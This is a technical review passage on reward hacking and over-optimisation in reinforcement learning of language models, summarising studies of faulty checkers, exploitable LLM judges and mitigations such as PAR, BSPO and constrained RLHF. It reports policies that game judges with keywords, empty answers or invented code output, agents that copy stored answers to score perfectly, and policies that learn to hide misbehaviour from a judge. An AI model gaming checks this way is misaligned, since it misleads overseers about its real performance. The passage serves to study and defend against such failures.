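Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting every correct answer in a common format had a similar effect, because the policy dropped that format and then learned normally. False acceptances that the policy could trigger were worse. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to the right one, almost every response passed by about step 50, so the rewards no longer distinguished good responses from bad and accuracy stalled.

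In two other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain keyword. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the keyword was a polite opening, and 0.6% when it was a word associated with programming. The polite opening left the arithmetic mostly intact, but with the programming word the policy also began to write code and invent the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

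A keyword that triggered acceptance only half the time did no such damage. This fits the 66% calculation, because training favors honest work when it passes more often than the trick. An imperfect check can therefore still be useful if it is unpredictable.

The judge's overall error rate didn't predict how training went. Training could collapse when the judge accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, but it only stalled when the judge accepted them on both sides, even though that meant more errors.

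### Systematic errors that did little harm

Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 simple Python tasks from MBPP. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 newer tests per task. Each set had five seeds, trained for 400 steps each. Zhang chose the main comparisons before collecting the data.

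The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on held-out tasks the two sets of policies differed by only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded responses that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. About 48% were wrong, and most of the rest failed because of quirks in the newer tests.

The share of false acceptances didn't grow during training, even when Zhang doubled its length. This is probably because the errors had little in common. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one task is useless for the next, so the models had no general trick to learn, such as a keyword that works on every prompt. The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and larger models may find patterns that these missed.

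Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, so a developer could write more tests for those tasks first.

### Programs, language models and both

Rule-based checkers tend to fail right answers, while language model judges tend to pass wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model judge failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. If these errors were random, the checker would keep about 90% of the learning signal and the judge about 50%. The survey gives exceptions, such as unit tests, which are programs but often pass wrong code.

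*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied rule-based and LLM judges for mathematics. When three popular rule-based checkers passed an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with answers that are more complicated to write.

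To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the program failed by comparing it with the stored reference answer. Training Qwen2.5-7B with this hybrid took about 26% more time and raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

More training with the program alone didn't close the gap, which conflicts with the idea that errors only slow learning. This is probably because the false rejections were concentrated on certain questions. If the checker never accepts the right answer to a question, a is zero for that question and more training on it doesn't help. The policy in Egashira and colleagues' format experiment could write its answer another way, but that doesn't help when the answer is complicated in every form. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers whose errors were even more uneven. It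 rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest.

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the language-model judge by fine-tuning it on labelled verdicts. On a fixed test set, it recognised 62% of the right answers that the rule-based judge had missed, up from 49%. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 updates, the reward jumped while the true accuracy, as estimated by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to give nearly empty or meaningless answers, which the judge accepted even though it was given the reference answer. The best checkpoint scored only 55.6%.

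The original, untuned model was also vulnerable, accepting 24% of nearly empty answers in a separate test, but the policy never found this weakness during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy would. A judge may therefore go unexploited in one training run only because the policy didn't find its flaws.

The most robust judge was xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing its reasoning first. The main attacks fooled it at most about 1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the true accuracy. They think written reasoning gives a response more opportunity to steer the verdict. xVerify had also been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone can't explain why the other judge was fragile. They tested xVerify in only one training run, so it is uncertain whether it would withstand longer training or stronger policies.

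### Does a stronger judge slow the hacking?

Many requirements have no reference answer, so the judge has to decide from the response alone. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied this case using GSM8K, but withheld its reference answers from the judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the judges had between 1 and 8 billion. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution and was asked whether the final answer was correct, yes or no. The reward was a calibrated score based on the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Training had no KL penalty.

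Wang set a threshold for each pair so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers. The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy, which began with 33% accuracy on held-out problems. The second column gives the probability, before training, that the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one.

| Judge | Ranks right above wrong | Wrong answers accepted at the start | In steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
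|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Every judge accepted far more wrong answers by the end of training. The larger judge in each family did better, but OLMo-2 7B did worse than the smaller Qwen2.5 3B. None of the 12 pairs of policy and judge improved average held-out accuracy by more than four points at any stage.

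Most of the hacks were ordinary mistakes. In one example that the 7B judge accepted, the policy worked through a word problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A program that compared this with the reference answer, 41, would have caught the error. Reference answers are therefore the best remedy where they exist, and a program should make the comparison whenever the format allows.

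The speed of the hacking may depend on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's, or only on the judge's own strength. Wang's comparison of the 0.5B policy under the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy under the 7B judge favors the second explanation. The first pair has the larger gap, so hacking should have been slower there if the gap determined the speed. Instead, the false acceptance rate rose 30% of the way from its initial value to 100% in about 17 steps, compared with about 45 in the second pair. The hacking also went further in the first pair, covering 82% of that distance compared with 41%.

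This favours the judge's own strength as the explanation. Across all 12 pairs, a judge's initial accuracy also correlated more strongly with how far the hacking went (−0.69) than the gap did (−0.30). But the difference between these correlations could be due to chance, and Wang concludes that 12 pairs are too few to separate the explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the judge is clearly weaker than the model it supervises.

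When a control run used correct verdicts in place of the judge's, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' errors had caused its lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have learned much from any judge in so few steps. But slow learning wouldn't explain the runs in which its accuracy collapsed, so those still count against the judges.

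Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, which a developer could easily have mistaken for learning. In the four pairs where Wang checked this, the policy was mostly giving its usual answer more consistently, and the share of problems where that answer was right had barely changed.

The study is a preprint by a single author, Wang, who directed it and checked the results while an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the text. Wang fixed most of the design in advance and reports the deviations. Because the study used one simple task and only two to four runs per pair, its ranking of judges is better supported than any particular number.

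### Adding more judges

Adding more judges to compensate for a weak one increases false rejections when every judge must pass a response. Seven independent judges that each fail 5% of good responses together fail about 30% of them.

Extra judges also don't necessarily catch more bad responses. When each judge covers a different requirement, as in CGPO, only one of them checks for any particular flaw. Suppose the factuality judge passes 95% of true answers and wrongly passes 20% of false ones, a difference of 0.75. If the other six judges each independently fail 5% of these answers, true or false, the difference shrinks to 0.75 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.55. Those judges may be necessary for their own requirements, but they slow the learning of factuality.

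Several judges can also check the same requirement. If three independent judges each pass 20% of bad responses and fail 5% of good ones, requiring all three to agree cuts false acceptances to 0.8% but raises false rejections to 14%. A majority vote improves on a single judge in both respects, with 10% false acceptances and 0.7% false rejections.

These figures assume that judges make errors independently, but language models trained on similar data don't. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. If each judge passes 20% of bad responses, nine independent judges would all pass a bad response about once in two million cases, while two would both pass it in 4% of cases. If one bad response in ten exploits a weakness that all the judges share, adding judges can't bring the false acceptance rate below 10%, and training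 then makes the responses that exploit this weakness more common.

Mixing judges from different families is a partial remedy. Wang tested Llama 3.2 3B as a judge on wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama. Those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges raised Llama's false acceptances by 7% to 36% of the possible increase. A second family would have caught many of these hacks, but the policies had trained only against Qwen. A policy trained against both families could learn to produce answers that fool both.

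### Abstaining and retraining

A judge can abstain when its confidence in a verdict is low, and the developer can leave that response out of the update. In an invented example, a judge passes 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, a difference of 0.70. Its confidence is low on 30% of each kind. On the other 70%, it passes 97% of the good responses and 5% of the bad ones, a difference of 0.92. Since abstaining discards 30% of the responses, the average signal over all responses is 0.7 × 0.92, or about 0.64, slightly less than the 0.70 without abstaining.

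So abstaining doesn't speed up learning if the errors are random. It helps by removing the doubtful region where a policy could find systematic errors. But because training then penalizes failing responses and not doubtful ones, the policy may drift towards responses that are hard to judge. Sending those responses to a person or a stronger judge avoids this but costs more. Abstaining doesn't protect against a judge that is confidently wrong, as the 7B judge was when it scored the sum of 31 at 0.82 out of 1.

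Retraining the judge addresses confident errors, but the result depends on the examples used. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on ordinary labelled answers, which made it more accurate but easier to fool. Wang describes another group's experiment in which a judge made resistant to short deceptive strings no longer showed sudden rises in false acceptances during training. The natural source of examples is the policy itself. The developer collects high-scoring responses during training, has people or a program label them, and adds the false acceptances to the judge's training data. The policy then trains against a judge that has been trained on its recent exploits, but not on any it finds later.

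Rewriting the judge's instructions takes fewer resources, but it may not help. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports results for six versions of a prompt for rating the quality of 54 code repositories. The original exactly matched the reference score for 46.3% of them. The next four versions, which added tighter definitions, caps on scores and checking steps, did no better. The last version made the judge write its reasons before the score instead of after, and exact agreement rose to 51.9%. That is only three more repositories than the original, and a model supplied most of the reference scores, so the gain is uncertain.

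Putting reasons first is also in tension with the robustness of xVerify, which writes no reasons. The two results measure different things, and reasoning can make a judge more accurate on ordinary responses while giving a policy more to exploit. A developer should therefore choose between the two formats by training a policy against each, as well as testing their accuracy on a fixed sample.

Training against a judge that reads the policy's reasoning can also teach the policy to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

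### Checks that a judge can't overrule

Wahi's system improves an agent by rewriting its prompt, without changing the model's parameters. One language model proposes edits, and the system keeps those that raise the agent's score on a set of test cases. Language models also grade part of the tests, and here too the optimisation exploited wrong verdicts.

One edit filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. Their pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects in contracts did not improve. In another case, agents found stored answers in their working folders and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to those files, the score was 68.1%.

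Even reference answers can be wrong. In one case, a data error reversed some human labels, so the agent lost points for correctly noticing missing tax clauses, and the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

Wahi's remedy is to make the language model's verdicts advisory. Programs check each proposed edit first, and a model's approval cannot override a program's rejection. The agent runs in an isolated environment without the answers, and the system undoes any edit that lowers the measured score. Over about 50 rounds of editing, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals, six of them because the score had dropped. The count is not entirely reliable, because it includes a broken prompt that, according to another passage, only a human audit caught. Wahi also reports no comparison with the same system running without the checks.

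One check is a test case that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a faulty case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents that had copied the answers passed it. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and investigates any perfect score. This could also work for training with reference answers, if the developer includes a few wrong ones and checks whether the policy starts to match them. It would reveal leaked answers but not a response that persuades the judge.

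Some judgements can't be checked by a program. In one of Wahi's examples, the judge gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness because the code looked conventional, although it never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. As a partial remedy, Wahi proposes capping the score for known defects, but hasn't measured whether this works. Each cap also has to be written in advance, and a policy in training would be rewarded for any defect that has no cap.

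## Stopping before the reward model fails

Judges catch only the failures that someone anticipated. Among responses that pass every judge, only the reward model's scores determine which ones training favours, so errors in those scores still affect the policy. A developer can reduce the damage by limiting how far training optimises the reward.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher measured reward stops indicating better responses. Finding that point is expensive because people have to rate responses from many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to rate the responses.

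Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They tested two ways of optimising. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's parameters alone, generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

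best-of-n: R(d) = d · ( α − β · d )

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · ( α − β · log d )

where α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and the whole gain is gone at 16. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, losing its gain at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

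Gao and colleagues tried several formulas before choosing these, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise by half a point on average for each extra proxy point, so it would keep rising as the proxy did. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that grow as the policy moves towards responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

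Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so in this experiment the larger policy didn't overoptimize the proxy sooner.

Later work extended the result in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall for methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They assume that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average true reward can improve by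 at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain, so K should grow with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but √M and M fitted much worse in every setting, so the returns from more data diminish quickly. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses, but did not use reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement,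 so a developer using PPO still has to find a suitable limit by experiment.

### Holding each reward at its peak

With several rewards, there may be no good moment to stop training, because each reward can stop being useful at a different time. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead hold each reward at its "proxy point", the value where true quality peaks (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*).

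Their policy, GPT-2, wrote the next line of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the line matches the one in the dataset, allowing for synonyms. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

The experiment used the average of six automatic measures to represent true quality, three of overlap with the original line and three of variety in wording. The measures were picked because they showed over-optimisation for both rewards, and their average wasn't intended to represent human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether the method controls over-optimisation where it exists, but not how common the problem is or whether people would like the results.

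Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on one reward at a time, METEOR or intent, without a KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell as each reward increased, which gave a separate peak for each. But the two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. When they fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards, its highest point was not at the two separate peaks. They set the targets at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. In a direct comparison, targets that accounted for the correlation gave better quality than targets set at the separate peaks.

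The version that performed best, ξ-PPO, solves

minimise KL( π ‖ π_ref ) subject to E[ rᵢ(x, y) ] = θᵢ for every reward i

where θᵢ is the target for reward i. Each reward has a multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but this one can become negative. If the intent score is 0.45, its multiplier rises and training pushes the score up. If the score stays at 0.51, the multiplier eventually drops below zero and training pushes it back down. The multipliers therefore set the weights between the rewards, and the developer doesn't have to. For stability, Moskovitz and colleagues kept each weight between −1 and 1.

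Two other versions use one-sided limits. µ-PPO minimises divergence while keeping each reward at or above its target. All-PPO maximises a weighted sum of the rewards while keeping each at or below its target.

Over five seeds, ξ-PPO and µ-PPO both reached higher quality than ordinary PPO. PPO had ten runs for tuning its fixed weights, the same number used to search for the peaks. ξ-PPO did slightly better than µ-PPO, possibly because µ-PPO let the intent score drift above its target. All-PPO did worse than both, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training, since its objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints hold them down. When they trained three times as long, ξ-PPO's quality held up better than PPO's. They present these results as curves, so the exact size of the gains is hard to state.

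The targets need to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% made quality improve faster at first but level off sooner. Raising them by 10% brought over-optimisation back.

### Finding the peak in a single run

Ten exploratory runs are practical with GPT-2 but not with a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets during training. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which requires quality scores but no gradients.

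With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of targets. ξ-PPO trains the policy to each pair in turn, and the developer measures the quality of the resulting policy. The search then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the worst pair is (0.20, 0.44) and the others are (0.22, 0.46) and (0.21, 0.48), where the first number in each pair is the METEOR target. The midpoint of the other two is (0.215, 0.47), so the next pair to try is (0.23, 0.50). If that pair gives the best quality so far, the search tries a point further in the same direction. If it gives poor quality, the search tries a point closer to the midpoint.

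The search reached good quality in one run of 256,000 steps, whereas ten exploratory runs and a final one, at 128,000 steps each, take about 1.4 million. Some searches settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable targets was small, so the three starting pairs may already have included a decent one.

The search again beat PPO in a further test that added BLEU, a measure of word overlap, as a third reward. But BLEU was also one of the six measures in the quality score, so unless it was removed from the score for this test, the policy was trained directly on part of its evaluation.

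Both ways of finding a peak require a trusted measure of quality. In a real run, this means human ratings or a held-out judge, which the developer has to consult repeatedly during the search. Because the search optimises the targets against that measure, a final evaluation should use a different one.

### The same score can hide falling quality

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented the constrained method in a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained Alpaca-7B against a learned reward model and measured true quality with a gold model built on Llama 3 8B. The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. They also saw the instability typical of multipliers.

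Many policies can have the same average reward. A clear answer and a padded one might both score 3, so a policy could move from one to the other while its reward stayed on target. Minimising KL divergence, as ξ-PPO does, should limit this movement. Dai, Chen and colleagues describe their version as keeping the reward below its peak, so it may have been closer to All-PPO, the weakest constrained version in the original study. Their result is still a good reason not to rely on a reward threshold alone.

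### KL limits and bounded rewards

A KL limit is simpler because it doesn't require a target for each reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't change the score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Dai, Chen and colleagues compared several penalty strengths and found that the gold score rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. A limit on distance from that point treats every direction alike, although the reward model may be accurate far away in one direction and wrong nearby in another.

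KL limits are weakest when a few responses have extreme scores. Suppose a nonsensical response has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 100 points to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, which almost any practical limit would allow.

Bounding the reward removes that incentive. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Preference as Reward (PAR), which uses the same formula as CGPO's calibrated reward. The formula compares each response with a fixed one and gives a value between 0 and 1. The experiments test PAR without judges. In the example, the nonsensical response could now add at most 0.01 to the average reward. As in CGPO, the formula also shrinks the differences between very high scores.

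Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and several alternatives. DeepSeek-V3, which was not used in training, compared the trained models' responses with those of the supervised model, and the win rates correct for differences in length. It also graded the trained models' responses on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Reward or reward model | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
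|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped near the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Separate score for length (ODIN) | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled to the running range | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping failed completely even though it bounds the reward, probably because its bounds were one standard deviation either side of the running mean and so rose with the policy's scores. PAR instead compares each response with a fixed reference.

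These figures come from the end of one pass through the data, not from each method's best checkpoint. They therefore show how well each method withstands overtraining, and the raw reward might have done much better with early stopping. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, or capping the raw reward at a fixed value, improved the win rate.

PAR helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think it mainly helps by stabilising the network that predicts rewards in PPO, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between high scores and may also undo the flattening.

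Bounding the reward doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses, so a response that scores well by exploiting the model's errors still ranks above a better one. When Xu and colleagues removed the judges from CGPO, programming scores collapsed even though they kept the calibrated reward.

### Ensembles and unfamiliar responses

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced two cautious ways to combine the scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models.

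Neither taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models nor penalising disagreement between them helps with an error that all the models share. Suppose four models score a misleading response 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and an honest one 1.2, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. Using the lowest scores (2.9 and 1.2) puts the misleading response further ahead than using the averages (3.05 and 2.18). A penalty for disagreement also favours the misleading response, because its scores are closer together.

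In Dai, Chen and colleagues' experiments, policies trained against ensembles of four reward models still over-optimised, whichever of the two methods was used to combine the models' scores. WARM, in the table above, averages the models' parameters instead of their scores. It prevented the collapse and used only as much compute during policy training as a single reward model, but PAR did better and requires training only one reward model.

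Dai, Chen and colleagues propose behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which aims to keep the policy's text similar to the reward model's training data. They add an output to the reward model that predicts the next token in that data. If the policy picks a token that is unsupported according to these predictions, training assigns it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their normal value, whereas a KL penalty affects every token whose probability changes.

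One test of whether support matters compared the policy's responses with the starting model's. The proxy and gold models agreed on which response was better in 75.9% of pairs when the policy's response contained only supported tokens, but in 58.1% when it contained an unsupported one. Random guessing would give about 50%.

BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three sizes of proxy, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Unsupported tokens stayed rare throughout BSPO training, but their number rose sharply in the older methods as over-optimisation set in. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where the KL penalty had already failed.

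But with 75.9% agreement, the proxy was still wrong about roughly one supported pair in four. The response in CGPO's example that lost a minus sign looks like an ordinary solution, so nothing in BSPO would penalise it. BSPO may also discourage good answers that use wording absent from the training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues tested it with a single reward and leave multiple rewards to future work.

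### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that fits this assumption, without trying to identify the reward model's errors.

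That worst case has an exact formula. If the proxy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, then the true reward improves by at least

r · E[ R_proxy ] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − E[ R_proxy ]² )

standard deviations. The averages are over the trained policy's behaviour, and χ² is another measure of its divergence from the reference, which grows very quickly when the policy favours behaviour that was rare before. Take r = 0.8 and an average proxy reward of 1. With χ² = 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With χ² = 5, the bound is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

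Maximising this bound gave better worst-case rewards than an earlier method, ORPO, in five environments designed to study reward hacking. ORPO penalises χ² but doesn't subtract the squared proxy reward from it.

For language models, the guarantee is probably too conservative to use directly. If each response counts as one action, a KL divergence of 5 implies that χ² is at least 147. With r = 0.8, the bound is positive only if the average proxy reward has risen by more than 7.3 standard deviations. The developer also has to estimate r, which again requires a trusted measure of quality.

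### Monitoring a run

All these methods leave some errors uncorrected, so a developer needs to be able to notice when a run goes wrong. Before training starts, the developer should set aside a fixed set of prompts and choose a held-out judge, preferably from a different model family than the training judges. At regular intervals, such as every 100 updates, the log should record:

- the average reward before the gate, and each judge's pass rate
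- response length and the false refusal rate
- KL divergence from the starting policy
- the held-out judge's win rate for the policy against the starting policy
- human ratings of a small sample, including responses that every judge passed

Most of these numbers are hard to interpret on their own. Length may rise because answers have become more complete, and training is meant to raise the pass rate. The warning sign is a training signal that improves while an independent measure doesn't. In Fu and colleagues' run with the raw reward, the proxy score kept rising while the win rate fell, and responses more than doubled in length.

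Here is an invented log for a run with a calibrated reward, in which the held-out judge compares responses to 1,000 prompts:

| Update | Reward | Pass every judge | Words | False refusals | KL | Held-out win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 71% | 210 | 8% | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 78% | 220 | 8% | 4 | 56% |
| 200 | 0.65 | 84% | 235 | 7% | 9 | 61% |
| 300 | 0.71 | 89% | 290 | 7% | 15 | 60% |
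| 400 | 0.78 | 94% | 380 | 6% | 24 | 54% |
| 500 | 0.84 | 97% | 455 | 6% | 36 | 47% |

The reward and the pass rate improve at every checkpoint, but the held-out win rate peaks at update 200. The one-point drop by update 300 could easily be chance, but responses have become 23% longer with no gain in quality, which is reason enough to have people read a sample. By update 400 the win rate is seven points below its peak, or about three standard errors. A rule set in advance, such as stopping when the win rate is more than two standard errors below its best value, would end the run there.

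The developer should then go back to the checkpoint from update 200 and retest it on new prompts, because the best of several checkpoints usually scores highest partly by luck. Continuing from update 400 with a corrected reward would waste training on undoing the damage.

Before resuming training, the developer should choose a fix based on what reviewers find in the responses from update 400. Suppose they check 100 responses that the factuality judge passed and find false claims in 22, compared with 6 in a sample from update 200. The policy has learned to produce false claims that the judge misses, so the developer should retrain the judge on the new examples or replace it. If the claims are true but the answers are padded with repetition, no existing judge covers the problem and the developer should add one. If reviewers prefer the earlier answers but can't name a checkable fault, the developer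 should train the reward model on new comparisons that include the later responses.

If the safety judge's pass rate and the false refusal rate rise together, the policy is probably refusing more often, and the developer should add harmless prompts and a judge that checks for needless refusals. If KL divergence keeps growing while the held-out win rate stays flat, further training adds risk without any measured benefit, so the developer can stop the run even though nothing has visibly gone wrong. Fu and colleagues found that with PAR, the win rate was still high when the reward began to level off, so a developer can use that point to decide when to pay for a larger human evaluation.
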